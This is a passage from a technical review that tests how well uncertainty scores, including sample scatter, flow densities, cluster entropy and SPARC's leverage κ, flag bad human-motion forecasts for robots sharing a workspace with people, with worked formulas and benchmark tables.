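The best evidence on windows in this family is older than DE-TGN. In Xu and colleagues' test on all 15 actions, rejecting the 4.3% of windows with a high dropout variance lowered the average error by only 2 mm, but removing so few windows can't change an average much. If every window counts equally, the rejected ones must have had an average error of roughly 100 mm (80 to 125 mm, allowing for rounding), which is nearly twice the overall average. So the rejected windows were worse than usual, but the test doesn't show how many other bad windows were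 missed, or whether using the wrist's speed would have worked as well.

### The scatter of sampled futures

Generative forecasters take a random code along with the observed motion and turn it into one possible future. Different codes give different futures, so the robot can sample 50 of them and measure how far apart they are. The usual measure is the average pairwise distance:

APD = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ‖

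where M is the number of samples and Ŷᵢ is a whole predicted motion. If the samples followed the true probabilities, the scatter would be a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and it could handle the two bins better than a single bell curve. It has no particular reason to widen when the observed motion is unfamiliar.

Designers often reward scatter for its own sake. Benchmarks count a higher APD as better, and they usually measure accuracy by the error of the closest of 50 samples. Suppose the worker goes left 95% of the time. A model that samples with the true probabilities has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of producing 50 samples that all go left, and then none is close to the truth if the worker goes right. A model that samples left and right equally often almost always covers both bins, so it can score better even though its probabilities are badly wrong. Its standard deviation would be 150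 mm instead of the correct 65 mm.

Some forecasters go further and push samples towards less likely futures. Ma and colleagues name DLow and STARS among them, in the paper that introduces their 2026 latent flow. These are some of the Human3.6M results they list:

| Forecaster | Scatter of 50 samples (APD) | Error of the closest sample | Implausibility (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS | 15.9 | 0.358 | 1.57 |
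| GSPS | 14.8 | 0.389 | 2.10 |
| DLow | 11.7 | 0.425 | 1.26 |
| CoMusion | 7.6 | 0.350 | 0.10 |
| ProbHMI | 6.7 | 0.364 | 0.65 |
| Latent flow | 4.8 | 0.333 | 0.09 |

Every row uses the same benchmark and actors, but the scatter varies by a factor of more than three, so most of that variation must come from the models rather than from how unpredictable the people were. The models with the widest scatter also predict less plausible motions. A robot that used STARS would keep clear of many places where a worker is unlikely to put a hand.

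Even for one trained model, the spread of the samples depends on runtime settings. The latent flow moves each sample from a random starting point to a predicted future in a series of numerical steps. On Human3.6M, the spread (APD) is 1.2 with one step, 3.4 with ten and 4.8 with a hundred, while the error of the closest sample changes much less (0.367, 0.330 and 0.333). An engineer who cut the steps from a hundred to ten to save time would lose almost a third of the spread with no loss of accuracy by that measure, and would have to reset the alarm threshold.

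Running ten steps instead of a hundred would cut the forecasting time on a desktop graphics card from 886 ms to 88 ms. The saving matters because, with a hundred steps, nearly half of a 2 s forecast is already in the past when the robot gets it.

A model's scatter could still be larger in windows where its error is larger. In examples that Ma and colleagues show, the latent flow's samples vary noticeably for a dancer's arms but little for people sitting, which is the pattern a monitor would need. But these are selected examples, and the benchmark's APD is an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't rank individual windows or samples. A proper test would keep one model and one setting fixed, compute the scatter for every window, and compare it with the error of the forecast the robot uses. The error of the closest of 50 samples is no substitute, because the robot can't know which sample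 is closest.

### Probabilities for whole motions

Scatter treats all samples alike. Some newer forecasters also compute a probability density for each sampled motion, which shows how likely the model considers it. They use invertible networks, which turn a pose x into a code z and can turn z back into exactly the same pose. The code follows a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, whose density is easy to calculate, and the density of the pose follows from

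log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term corrects for the stretching and squeezing of space between poses and codes.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built the forecaster ProbHMI this way in *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks*. At each future frame, a small recurrent network predicts the mean and variance of the next code. ProbHMI draws a code from that distribution, converts it into a pose, and feeds the pose back in to predict the next frame. The network learns the variance from the same Gaussian loss as before, but the residuals are now differences between codes.

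ProbHMI defines a sample's uncertainty as its quantile, or its position in the predicted distribution. A sample at the 50th percentile is in the middle and is the most likely, while one at the 25th percentile is further out. ProbHMI uses the same quantile at every frame, so each motion has a single value. This value can rank samples within a window but cannot rank one window against another, because every forecast has a 50th percentile, even one that is completely wrong. The predicted variance of the codes might work as a window score, but the paper tests the quantiles.

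Each recorded motion has only one actual future, so for each test window on Human3.6M, Ma and colleagues looked for other windows with a similar past and used what happened next in those as stand-ins for the true distribution. They sorted the stand-ins by distance from the actual future and compared them with ProbHMI's forecasts at the 50th, 45th, 40th and 25th percentiles. They describe the distances as low and conclude that ProbHMI captures the most probable futures accurately.

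However, they excluded windows with fewer than 50 stand-ins, which is reasonable for estimating a distribution but removes the unusual movements that a monitor has to handle. The stand-ins are also only as good as the match between pasts. Two workers can lift a hand in the same way for different reasons, and the robot might be able to infer from the state of the assembly which part comes next.

ProbHMI took 195 ms per forecast on an older graphics card. On the same machine, HumanMAC, which generates forecasts by diffusion (gradually removing noise), took 3,453 ms, so the 2 s it forecasts would have passed before the result was ready. ProbHMI is far more practical, but at 25 frames a second, almost five new frames arrive while it runs.

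The latent flow of 2026 was meant to improve on ProbHMI's quantiles with a density for the whole motion. Its training has two stages. An invertible network first learns codes for whole motions, arranged in up to 16 Gaussian clusters that the training process finds without action labels. A second network then learns to move a code towards the future. The starting point is the code for a person who freezes in the last observed pose, plus random noise. The second network gives a velocity v for the code at each moment t of an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1, and the density changes along the way:

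log p(z₁) = log p(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂z) dt

Where the flow spreads neighbouring codes apart, the trace tr(∂v/∂z) is positive and the density falls. Correcting for the conversion from code to motion gives the density of the final forecast. The formula is exact, but the program estimates the trace with random vectors to save time, which adds some noise to the computed density.

The error-by-rank scores in the previous section, where the flow beat ProbHMI and Motron on Human3.6M, use the error averaged over the whole motion. For the error in the last frame, 2 s ahead, the flow scores 0.137, ProbHMI 0.139 and Motron 0.151 (lower is better), so the flow's advantage over ProbHMI nearly disappears. On AMASS, ProbHMI is slightly ahead at the last frame too (0.141 against 0.144).

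The flow may also score better partly because its samples are less spread out, since even a poor ordering looks good on this measure when the samples have similar errors. The flow has the lowest APD of the three models and Motron the highest (7.2), which matches the order of their scores. Ma and colleagues call the estimates "well-calibrated", but the test uses only the order of the probabilities, so it would give the same result if every density were a thousand times too large.

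The test appears to rank samples, so it also does not show whether the density can distinguish a good window from a bad one. A second test in the paper measures the average log-density each model gives to the true future, where higher is better. The flow scores 1.584 on Human3.6M, compared with 1.319 for Motron and −0.134 for a version of the flow with a single Gaussian in place of the clusters. This shows that the clusters help the model describe human motion, but the result is again an average over the dataset.

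Computing a score for each window would add negligible computation, because the model already outputs the sampled futures and their densities. The average of −log p over these samples estimates the entropy of the forecast, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Researchers could sort windows by this entropy and check whether the errors rise with it.

Such a score may miss some bad windows. Ma and colleagues report that the clusters work poorly for detecting anomalies, so a low density may be a weak sign that a movement is unfamiliar. If one kind of movement dominates the training data, the clusters may also collapse into one. They add that the forecasts tend to continue the observed motion, while people sometimes change what they are doing. When a worker suddenly pulls a hand back, the flow may have given a high density to the reach that didn't happen.

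### Comparing the forecast with familiar motions

The remaining method needs no change to the forecaster. Saadatnejad and colleagues trained a separate network to compress motions into short codes and to sort the codes of the training motions into clusters, with the number of clusters chosen automatically. At runtime this network takes the finished forecast and computes the probability pₖ that it belongs to each cluster k. The score is the entropy:

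H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If there are four clusters and a forecast belongs to one with 97% probability and to each of the others with 1%, its entropy is 0.17. A forecast that fits all four equally well has the maximum entropy, 1.39. A high value means the forecast doesn't clearly resemble any familiar type of motion.

The method is attractive because it works with any forecaster, including one whose inner workings the robot's builder cannot access. Saadatnejad and colleagues present it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the network takes only the forecast as input, so the entropy may be low when the worker does something strange and the forecaster predicts an ordinary reach. It would also be low for the ambiguous reach if the forecast showed a clear movement to the left bin.

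In the main test, they trained the forecaster and the clusters only on walking from Human3.6M and then used the scores to separate walking from sitting:

| Score | AUROC, sitting against walking | Time per forecast | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.87 | 6.3 ms | 3 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.90 | 10.4 ms | 5 |
| Dropout, 5 runs | 0.90 | 9.6 ms | 1 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 0.92 | 19.0 ms | 1 |
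| Cluster entropy | 0.95 | 6.2 ms | 1 |

This test ranks windows by whether the action is familiar, not by the size of the error. It is also easy, because a sitting person's legs are bent and mostly still, so a rule based on the knees might do as well. The differences in the table come from one pair of action groups and may not hold for subtler changes, such as a worker picking up a familiar part with the other hand. All five scores are fast enough for a camera at 25 frames a second, although the ensembles and dropout would be slower with larger forecasters.

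The researchers also tested the score on motions that no person could make. The average entropy was 0.085 on the normal test data, 1.53 after they shuffled the joints, and 2.18 after they shuffled the order of the frames. The score clearly separates impossible motions from normal ones, which could be useful if a camera mixes up the joints, but a forecast can be wrong and still look like normal human movement.

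The most informative result for a monitor compares two datasets. Saadatnejad and colleagues trained everything on AMASS and then also tested on 3DPW, which contains people filmed with a moving phone camera:

| Forecaster | Entropy, AMASS | Error, AMASS | Entropy, 3DPW | Error, 3DPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 0.449 | 85.7 mm | 0.566 | 64.4 mm |
| HRI | 0.351 | 43.8 mm | 0.463 | 43.6 mm |
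| STS-GCN | 0.332 | 45.5 mm | 0.455 | 42.6 mm |
| ST-Trans, with the uncertainty loss | 0.336 | 35.9 mm | 0.439 | 40.0 mm |

The entropy is higher on the unfamiliar dataset for all four forecasters, but the error is higher only for ST-Trans. The error is practically unchanged for HRI and lower for the other two. Saadatnejad and colleagues see this as support for their score, since it detects that the data are new even when the error doesn't rise. That is a fair argument if the aim is to detect unfamiliar data, but the same result counts against using the score to warn of bad forecasts.

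The likely explanation is that 3DPW is unfamiliar but easier to predict. Repeating the last pose as the forecast works better there, which suggests people move less within each window. A robot moved from the laboratory to a calm workplace might therefore raise more alarms even though its forecasts were as good as before. Within either dataset, windows with higher entropy may still have larger errors, but averages over whole datasets can't show whether they do.

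## How well does the SPARC score pick out high-error windows?

Hossain and colleagues sorted individual Human3.6M windows by their SPARC score, κ (kappa), which measures how far a window lies from the bulk of the training data. The 10% of windows with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average MPJPE. That is clearly better than chance, but most of the total error was in the other 90%, which would not have raised an alarm. The test windows also probably all came from one actor.

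### How SPARC computes κ

SPARC builds on siMLPe, the simple forecaster introduced in *Back to MLP* (2022). The network converts the observed motion into a sum of slow and fast waves (a discrete cosine transform), processes it, and converts the result back into a list of features φₜ for each future frame t. For a skeleton with 22 joints, the list has 67 entries, one for each of the 66 joint coordinates plus a constant. A final linear layer turns the features into the forecast:

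μₜ = Bₜᵀ φₜ

Here μₜ is the predicted displacement of each joint from the last observed pose, and Bₜ is a matrix of weights.

Hossain and colleagues keep the rest of the network fixed and treat only the weights in Bₜ as uncertain. They start from a broad bell curve over the possible weights. Each training window then narrows the curve in the direction of its own features, and a matrix Λₜ keeps the tally:

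Λₜ = λ₀I + Σᵢ φₜ(xᵢ) φₜ(xᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training windows xᵢ, and λ₀ sets how narrow the curve is at the start. Λₜ is large in directions that the training data cover well and small in the others. When one averages the forecast over all the plausible weights, the result is a Gaussian with covariance κₜΣₜ, where

κₜ = 1 + φₜᵀ Λₜ⁻¹ φₜ

The second term, which statisticians call the leverage of the window, represents epistemic uncertainty. Σₜ represents aleatoric uncertainty. A separate part of the network predicts Σₜ from the observed motion, including how errors are correlated across neighbouring frames and connected joints. For instance, if the predicted elbow is too far left, the predicted wrist probably is too. Because κₜ is a single number for the whole body, it widens the distribution without changing these correlations. Computing κₜ takes about 4,500 multiplications (67²) per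 future frame, which is negligible for a neural network.

The formula is exact if the linear model with Gaussian noise is right and Σₜ is known. SPARC then blends κₜ with an average over the whole forecast and can raise the result to a power. Hossain and colleagues choose the blend weight and the power on held-out training windows to get a good likelihood and narrow intervals, not to detect bad forecasts.

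### Four training windows

Suppose the network has only two features, and the four training windows have features (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). If λ₀ is small enough to ignore, Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4. The table gives κ for four new windows. Its last column gives the square root of κ, because κ multiplies the variance and the width of an interval depends on the standard deviation.

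| New window | Features φ | Leverage | κ | Interval width, relative to no leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar direction | (3, 0) | 9/100 = 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Rare direction | (0, 3) | 9/4 = 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| Familiar direction, much larger | (15, 0) | 225/100 = 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| Gap between the training windows | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two windows have features of the same length, but the second feature hardly varied in training, so the training data barely constrain its weight. If Σ gave the wrist a standard deviation of 20 mm, κ would raise it to 21 mm in the first window and 36 mm in the second. A monitor's uncertainty should rise like this when a worker does something new.

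The third window gets the same κ as the second because its features, although in a familiar direction, are far outside the training range. The forecast is linear in the features, so doubling them doubles the predicted displacement. It also quadruples the leverage, so κ may partly measure how far the network expects the person to move. The constant feature complicates this slightly, since it makes leverage depend on the distance from the average training window. But people move in all directions, so the average displacement is probably close to zero, and windows with large predicted movements should still tend to have a high κ. A robot could get much of that information from the forecast alone.

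The fourth window gets the lowest possible κ even though no training window is near it, because leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data rather than distance to the nearest example. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) relates this kind of uncertainty to the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. The fourth window lies inside the hull, so by that standard it isn't an extrapolation. A worker who combined two familiar movements in a new way might produce a window like this.

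### κ is probably close to 1 for most windows

The widening by a factor of 1.8 depends on having only four training windows. Each has a leverage of 0.5, so their leverages add up to 2, the number of features. The leverages of the training windows cannot add up to more than the number of features, however many windows there are. With 67 features and n training windows, the average leverage in training is therefore at most 67/n.

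For example, *3D Skeleton-based Human Motion Prediction with Manifold-Aware GAN* (2022) cuts the recordings of six Human3.6M actors into 2,769 non-overlapping training windows of 75 frames. With that many windows, the average leverage would be at most 0.024, and a typical interval would widen by about 1%. New windows can have much higher leverage than the training average, but κ probably changes most intervals very little before SPARC raises κ to a power.

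Overlapping windows make κ smaller still. If each of the four windows in the example appeared 1,000 times, κ for the rare direction would fall from 3.25 to 1.002, although the copies contain no new information. Neighbouring windows of human motion are nearly copies of each other, so the size of κ depends on how closely an engineer spaces the windows. The ranking of the windows would stay the same, which is enough for an alarm, but an engineer who retrained SPARC with a different spacing would have to set the alarm threshold again.

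### The tenth of windows with the highest κ

Take the average error over all windows as 1. The tenth with the highest κ contributes 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.179 of the total, so the average over the other nine tenths is

(1 − 0.179)/0.9 = 0.912

This agrees with the reduction of about 9% that Hossain and colleagues report for removing the flagged tenth. If the overall average error were 60 mm, the flagged windows would average 107 mm and the others 55 mm. The flagged tenth holds about 18% of the total error, compared with 10% for a random tenth, and the other 82% is in unflagged windows.

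Much of that 82% is ordinary error that no monitor should flag. What matters more is how many of the worst windows κ catches, and the two published figures don't settle that, because it depends on how unevenly the errors are distributed. Suppose the flagged tenth is a mixture of typical windows from the worst tenth and typical windows from the rest. The ratio of 1.79 then implies the following:

| Average error of the worst tenth, relative to all windows | Share of the worst tenth that κ flags | Reduction in average error with perfect ranking |
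|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 81% | 11% |
| 2.5 times | 57% | 17% |
| 3 times | 46% | 22% |
| 4 times | 34% | 33% |

The same result could therefore come from a monitor that catches four in five of the worst windows or one that catches only a third. Reporting the recall, or the error of the worst tenth, would have shown which it was. The mixture is also a simplification. If κ mostly catches the milder cases among the worst tenth, its recall would be higher than in the table, but it would miss the largest errors.

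Hossain and colleagues add that the error rises steadily with κ, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of cut-off. If the error rises from each tenth of the windows to the next, the tenth with the second-highest κ must have between 0.91 and 1.79 times the average error. Flagging a fifth of the windows would then cover between 27% and 36% of the total error, but a robot would have twice as many suspect windows to handle.

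For comparison, the windows that Xu and colleagues' dropout monitor rejected on Human3.6M had roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times the average error. The two results can't show which score is better, because the dropout monitor used a different forecaster and flagged a smaller share of windows, which should make a high average error among them easier to achieve.

### Would a simpler score do as well?

The main paper does not compare κ with other scores for finding high-error windows. Given how leverage works, predicted displacement seems to be the most important baseline. Researchers should also compute the ratio within each Human3.6M action, because some actions are much harder to forecast than others.

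Another obvious candidate is SPARC's own total predicted variance, κₜΣₜ. The monitor uses only κ, which, like any purely epistemic score, should miss the ambiguous reach between the two bins. An alarm based on the total variance might catch it.

The choice of joints matters too. κₜ is a single score for the whole body, so it can't show whether the forecast is uncertain for the wrist or for the foot. When SPARC builds its prediction intervals, it computes a separate scale for each joint from the constant and the three features at that joint's place in the list. A per-joint scale could suit a robot arm better. However, the final layer can mix all the features, so those three may not describe that joint alone. Hossain and colleagues give the decile result for the whole-body score and the whole-body error.

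### Half an hour of one actor

Hossain and colleagues randomly shuffled what they call the official evaluation windows of each dataset, used the first 512 for calibration, and computed all their metrics on the next 1,024. They used split conformal calibration, which resizes the intervals according to errors on held-out windows but does not change the network or κ.

*Back to MLP* uses a standard split of the seven Human3.6M actors: five for training, one for validation, and one (S5) for testing. It takes 256 test windows for each of 15 actions, or 3,840 in total. *Multi-Resolution Haar Network* (2025) follows the same split, and SPARC probably does too, since it builds on siMLPe. If so, all 1,536 of SPARC's windows show the same person.

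The windows also overlap. According to *3D Skeleton-based Human Motion Prediction with Manifold-Aware GAN*, each actor performed each action in two long recordings, and the test actor's recordings yield only 644 non-overlapping 75-frame windows. That is about 32 minutes of motion at 25 frames a second. *History Repeats Itself* (2020) describes the usual 256 windows per action as random excerpts from such recordings. If SPARC's windows are also 75 frames long and start at random points, a rough calculation suggests that about four in five evaluation windows share frames with at least one calibration window.

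This overlap is a bigger problem for the prediction intervals than for κ. Hossain and colleagues compute Λ from the training actors, so the ranking by κ gains nothing from the calibration windows. But an alarm threshold set on those windows would already fit the test person. The overlap also reduces the amount of evidence, because the roughly 102 windows in the flagged tenth may show only a few dozen separate movements. The main paper gives no margin of error for the ratio of 1.79.

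The result carries over to one person the network had not seen in training, but it doesn't show how much the ratio varies between people. It also can't show what happens at a new site, because S5 performed the same 15 actions in the same studio as the training actors. Hossain and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five different shuffles and found that coverage and interval width were stable, but each shuffle only redraws the sample from the same recordings. A worker who is shorter than any of the actors, or who wears a tool belt and turns from the hips, could have a high κ all day or a low κ with large errors.

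To test this, researchers would have to hold out all the recordings of several people, set the threshold on some of those people, and count alarms and misses separately for each of the others. To test performance at a new site, they would have to hold out all the recordings from one workplace.

### What the benchmark ranks measure

Hossain and colleagues tested SPARC much more widely as a probabilistic forecaster than as a monitor. They compared it with 17 other methods on nine combinations of dataset and protocol. Since the datasets use different units, they ranked the methods on each one and averaged the ranks. The table shows some of the results, where lower is better. Likelihood means the negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives a high probability to what happened. MeanFT is a fine-tuned siMLPe without an uncertainty output, and Bridge-CQR predicts the ends of an interval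 directly and then calibrates them.

| Method | Position error | Likelihood | Width of calibrated intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 4.39 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| MeanFT | 2.22 | 6.11 | – |
| Bridge-CQR | 4.61 | 3.00 | 9.11 |
| CoMusion | 6.06 | 6.44 | 3.78 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.22 | 5.56 | 5.39 |

SPARC has the best likelihood on all nine, and its forecasts are nearly as accurate as those of the best methods. That is a strong result for a method that runs the network once. However, ranks don't show the size of the differences, and the comparison with forecasters that output only positions favors SPARC, because Hossain and colleagues gave those forecasters a fixed standard deviation of 17 mm for every coordinate. When a coordinate is off by 50 mm, the squared-error term of the loss is 4.3. A standard deviation of 50 mm would reduce that term to 0.5 and add only 1.1 to the loss for the extra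 width. A fixed value matched to the typical error at each horizon would have been a harder baseline to beat.

The likelihood rank is also weak evidence about κ. When Hossain and colleagues compared versions of their own method, most of the improvement came from modelling how errors are correlated across frames and joints. Among these versions, a basic one with κ had an average rank of 5.28 for accuracy and likelihood combined. Modelling the correlations improved this to 3.94, and adding the skeleton's structure improved it to 2.47. The version they recommend, which blends κ across the forecast, ranks slightly worse at 3.17 but has narrower calibrated intervals. A forecaster can therefore rank first on likelihood because it describes ordinary errors well, even if its score is mediocre at separating bad windows from good ones.

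### κ depends on the features

Hossain and colleagues warn against treating κ as a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs, because it depends on the features the network has learned. They name poorly aligned features as a limitation, and say that thresholds tuned on held-out data come with no formal guarantee.

The danger is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones (*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, 2024). Suppose the worker twists under the table to pick up a dropped part. siMLPe learned its features to forecast ordinary movements, so they may omit whatever makes this twist unusual. If they resemble the features of a normal reach, κ will be close to 1 and the forecast will show a normal reach. Changing Λ or the threshold cannot recover the missing information.

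An ensemble has some protection against this, because each network learns its own features and the networks may not all ignore the same thing. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists the failure to capture uncertainty about features as a basic limitation of last-layer methods. It cites an experiment in which dropout in the last layer alone gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or of a deep ensemble. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) studies a related design, with several final layers on one frozen set of features, and also finds that any improvement in detection depends on the quality of the features.

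*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty in the last layer with uncertainty in all the weights, using linear approximations of the network for both. Neither the theory nor a large set of experiments showed a meaningful advantage for including all the weights, which weakens the objection that κ is a crude shortcut. But both approximations start from a single trained network, so both miss whatever that network has learned to ignore. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a last layer can replace several separately trained networks.

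Training the features together with the Bayesian layer might help. SPARC trains its forecaster first and adds the Bayesian layer afterwards. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* reports advantages from joint training in a simulation study. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) also build the Bayesian layer into training, and their method detected unfamiliar inputs better than their baselines did. Like SPARC, it needs only one run, so it would take little computation on a robot. Neither result concerns human motion or the ranking of errors.

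### People working beside robots

Three of SPARC's datasets are closer to the shared table than Human3.6M is: CHICO, AnDy and HA4M, which records people doing an assembly task. Hossain and colleagues include all three in their ranks for accuracy, likelihood and interval width, but the main paper reports κ as a monitor only on Human3.6M. It refers to a supplementary section called "Epistemic scale diagnostics" for the details, but the supplement does not appear to be publicly available. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether κ picks out high-error windows on CHICO, HA4M or AnDy, or whether it beats any baseline there.

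Success on Human3.6M may not carry over to these datasets. Assembly work is repetitive, so most windows may have a similar κ, and the errors that matter may come from small changes, such as a hand going to the wrong bin. Hossain and colleagues also tune the uncertainty settings separately for each dataset, so their results do not show how well a threshold set on studio recordings would work on a production line.

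SPARC also takes only the person's motion as input. In CHICO, the robot arm shares the worker's space, and a worker may pull back because the arm has just swung towards them. Until then, the worker's motion can look like an ordinary reach, which would give it a low κ. Liu and colleagues point out that few forecasters for collaborative work model how the person and the robot affect each other, which is why AINet takes the motion of both as input. A Bayesian last layer on the features of such a network could, in principle, give a high κ when the worker's movement is familiar but the robot's is not.

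## Which errors does the spread miss, and what other signals catch them?

A risk monitor that relies on spread misses a bad forecast when the spread is narrow but the prediction is wrong. Sometimes the observed frames contained signs of the error that the forecaster failed to use. If there were no such signs, no score computed from those frames could have flagged the error. Engineers need to distinguish these cases to know whether a better uncertainty score would help.

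### Why a wrong forecast can have a narrow spread

If the workers in the training data nearly always reached for the left bin, a forecaster may confidently predict left when a new worker goes right. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its networks learned from the same recordings. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes such failures in road-traffic forecasts as often silent, meaning that the predicted paths look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise, but accuracy drops sharply. Guo and Su take this from earlier work and did not measure it.

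Whether a score could have caught the error depends on why the worker went right. If the left bin was empty, a forecaster that also receives the state of the bins could have learned to expect a reach to the right. If the worker stood in an unusual way, the joints might show that the input was unfamiliar. If nothing observable distinguishes the two reaches, a score can only reflect how often people go right, and here the training data gave the wrong frequency.

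A worker can also start a normal reach and then pull the hand back because a colleague calls. The frames observed before the call show an ordinary reach, so no score computed from them can distinguish this window from those of completed reaches. A well-calibrated forecaster could at most widen every similar forecast a little. If 2% of reaches end 300 mm away from where the rest end, this adds a standard deviation of 300 · √(0.02 · 0.98) = 42 mm to all of them. A threshold on the spread would then flag either all of these reaches or none.

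The controller has the robot arm's planned path in advance, so a score that takes this path as input, as well as the worker's joints, might anticipate when the worker will pull back from the moving arm, if the training recordings contain enough such encounters. Workers may also react when the monitor's alarm makes the arm brake, and recordings made without the monitor contain no such reactions.

The camera system can also produce a skeleton that looks normal but is wrong. According to *Scriboora*, pose estimators usually fill in hidden joints without marking them as guesses, and their errors tend to persist, such as a forearm that is too short in every frame. Averaging over frames does not remove such an error. A score computed from the skeleton could catch a forearm that changes length between frames, but not a steady error within the normal human range. Detecting that kind of error requires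 the tracker's own confidence or another sensor.

Other signals have a better chance of catching the error when the worker twists under the table for a dropped part, because the observed frames already show unusual motion. If the twist has the same features as a normal reach, any score based on those features misses it, but a score computed from the raw joints or by a separately trained network could still catch it.

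### A wide spread with a correct forecast

The opposite error wastes time. Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give an example with a simulated arm that makes 15 reaches between three target areas, A, B and C. During each reach, one network repeatedly forecasts how the motion will continue, and another classifies which target the forecast motion leads to. A majority vote over these predictions then decides the target.

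The vote among individual predictions was right for 14 of the 15 reaches. In three of those 14, only 54–58% of the predictions appear to have been correct. In the one error, a reach from C to B, 42% were correct and the other 58% were presumably for A, the only other possible target from C. A monitor that flagged every reach where the winning target got 58% of the predictions or less would catch this error but also flag three correct forecasts. A lower cutoff would miss the error. Fifteen reaches are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

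The robot could avoid some of these alarms by considering only disagreement that affects its own path. If A and B are both far from where the arm is about to move, it makes no difference which one the worker is reaching for.

### Forecasts from camera poses

*Scriboora* measured how three forecasters perform when their input poses come from cameras instead of motion capture. The first two columns below show forecasters trained on about 11.5 hours of other motion-capture recordings, then tested on Human3.6M without further training. Both columns cover the same people and movements, and only the source of the input poses differs. The last column shows the same designs trained from scratch on camera poses from Human3.6M. All errors are distances from the motion-capture position 1 s ahead.

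| Forecaster | Motion-capture input | Camera input | Camera input, trained on camera poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EqMotion | 156 mm | 856 mm | 185 mm |
| EMPMP | 165 mm | 229 mm | 195 mm |
| MotionConformer | 149 mm | 228 mm | 183 mm |

EqMotion is nearly as accurate as the best model on clean input but almost useless on camera poses. It does well again after training on camera poses, so it probably failed because the noisy input was unfamiliar. This training doesn't need new motion-capture labels, because the tracker's own later output can serve as the target. Fine-tuning MotionConformer this way on just under two hours of camera poses reduced its error from 228 to 177 mm.

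A deployed robot can compare its forecasts only with the tracker's output, so it underestimates its errors. At 400 ms, the fine-tuned MotionConformer's forecasts are 67 mm from the tracker's later estimate of the pose but 95 mm from the true pose. The 165 mm error given at the start for MotionConformer on detector input was also measured against the tracker's output. Measured against the true pose, it was 183 mm.

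*Scriboora* measured errors only, so it doesn't show whether an uncertainty score would have risen along with EqMotion's error. Zhang and Cui have designed a test that comes closer to this question. They write that nobody has tested motion forecasters on estimated input, which *Scriboora* contradicts for EqMotion, one of the forecasters they compare with PhysMoP. But PhysMoP's physics component may have a particular problem with such input, because it works from three recent frames, the minimum for estimating an acceleration:

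a = (xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂) / Δt²

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the acceleration has standard deviation √6 · σ/Δt². With σ = 10 mm and 25 frames a second (Δt = 0.04 s), this is about 15 m/s², one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. A constant offset in the positions would not affect the acceleration, but the forecast would still start from the wrong place.

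One of their proposals is to draw many possible pose histories from the tracker's stated uncertainty, forecast from each one, and use the scatter of the forecasts as the spread. They would draw the error in each frame independently, which they call conservative. That is plausible for the physics component, which amplifies independent errors. But a forecaster that in effect averages over the history would cancel them out, making its spread too small for a steady error such as the short forearm. They plan to test this on 3DPW by comparing clean, estimated, sampled and smoothed histories and checking how often the 90% intervals contain the truth.

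Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, have results for a simpler task, the paths of pedestrians in surveillance video. For each observed position, they give the forecaster a mean and a covariance. The covariance combines the uncertainty in each detection with uncertainty about which detection belongs to the person:

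Σ = Σₖ wₖ Σₖ,det + Σₖ wₖ (μₖ − μ̄)(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

Here wₖ is the weight of detection k, μₖ is its position, Σₖ,det is its covariance and μ̄ is the weighted average position. If two equally likely detections are 1 m apart, the second term adds a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the line between them. The version with the best overall results also trains the forecaster on errors that drift from frame to frame, as a tracker's errors do. In that version, the forecaster also learns to match the average predictions of a teacher network that receives clean histories.

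The table gives their results for regions meant to contain 95% of true positions, on street video from Oxford with real tracker output:

| Forecaster | Coverage, clean training | Area, clean training | Coverage, noise-aware training | Area, noise-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 25.6% | 0.84 m² | 86.2% | 8.03 m² |
| MART | 83.3% | 10.8 m² | 97.5% | 8.79 m² |
| SingularTrajectory | 75.0% | 5.62 m² | 95.0% | 6.99 m² |

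After clean training, VISTA's regions contained the person only a quarter of the time. Noise-aware training raised that share considerably but made the regions almost ten times as large. A circle with the new area would have a radius of 1.6 m, which is far too wide for a robot and a person sharing a table. MART's regions became both smaller and more reliable, probably because its forecasts became more accurate, so better coverage does not always require larger regions.

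A monitor needs the regions to widen when tracking is poor, and these averages don't show whether they do. Da Silva Martins and colleagues also describe their covariance as a simple stand-in for a calibrated estimate. They split each video by time, not by person, so the same pedestrian may appear in both training and test data. Their method does not cover identity switches that have already happened. If the tracker has swapped two workers and now has a clear view of the wrong one, it may report very little uncertainty.

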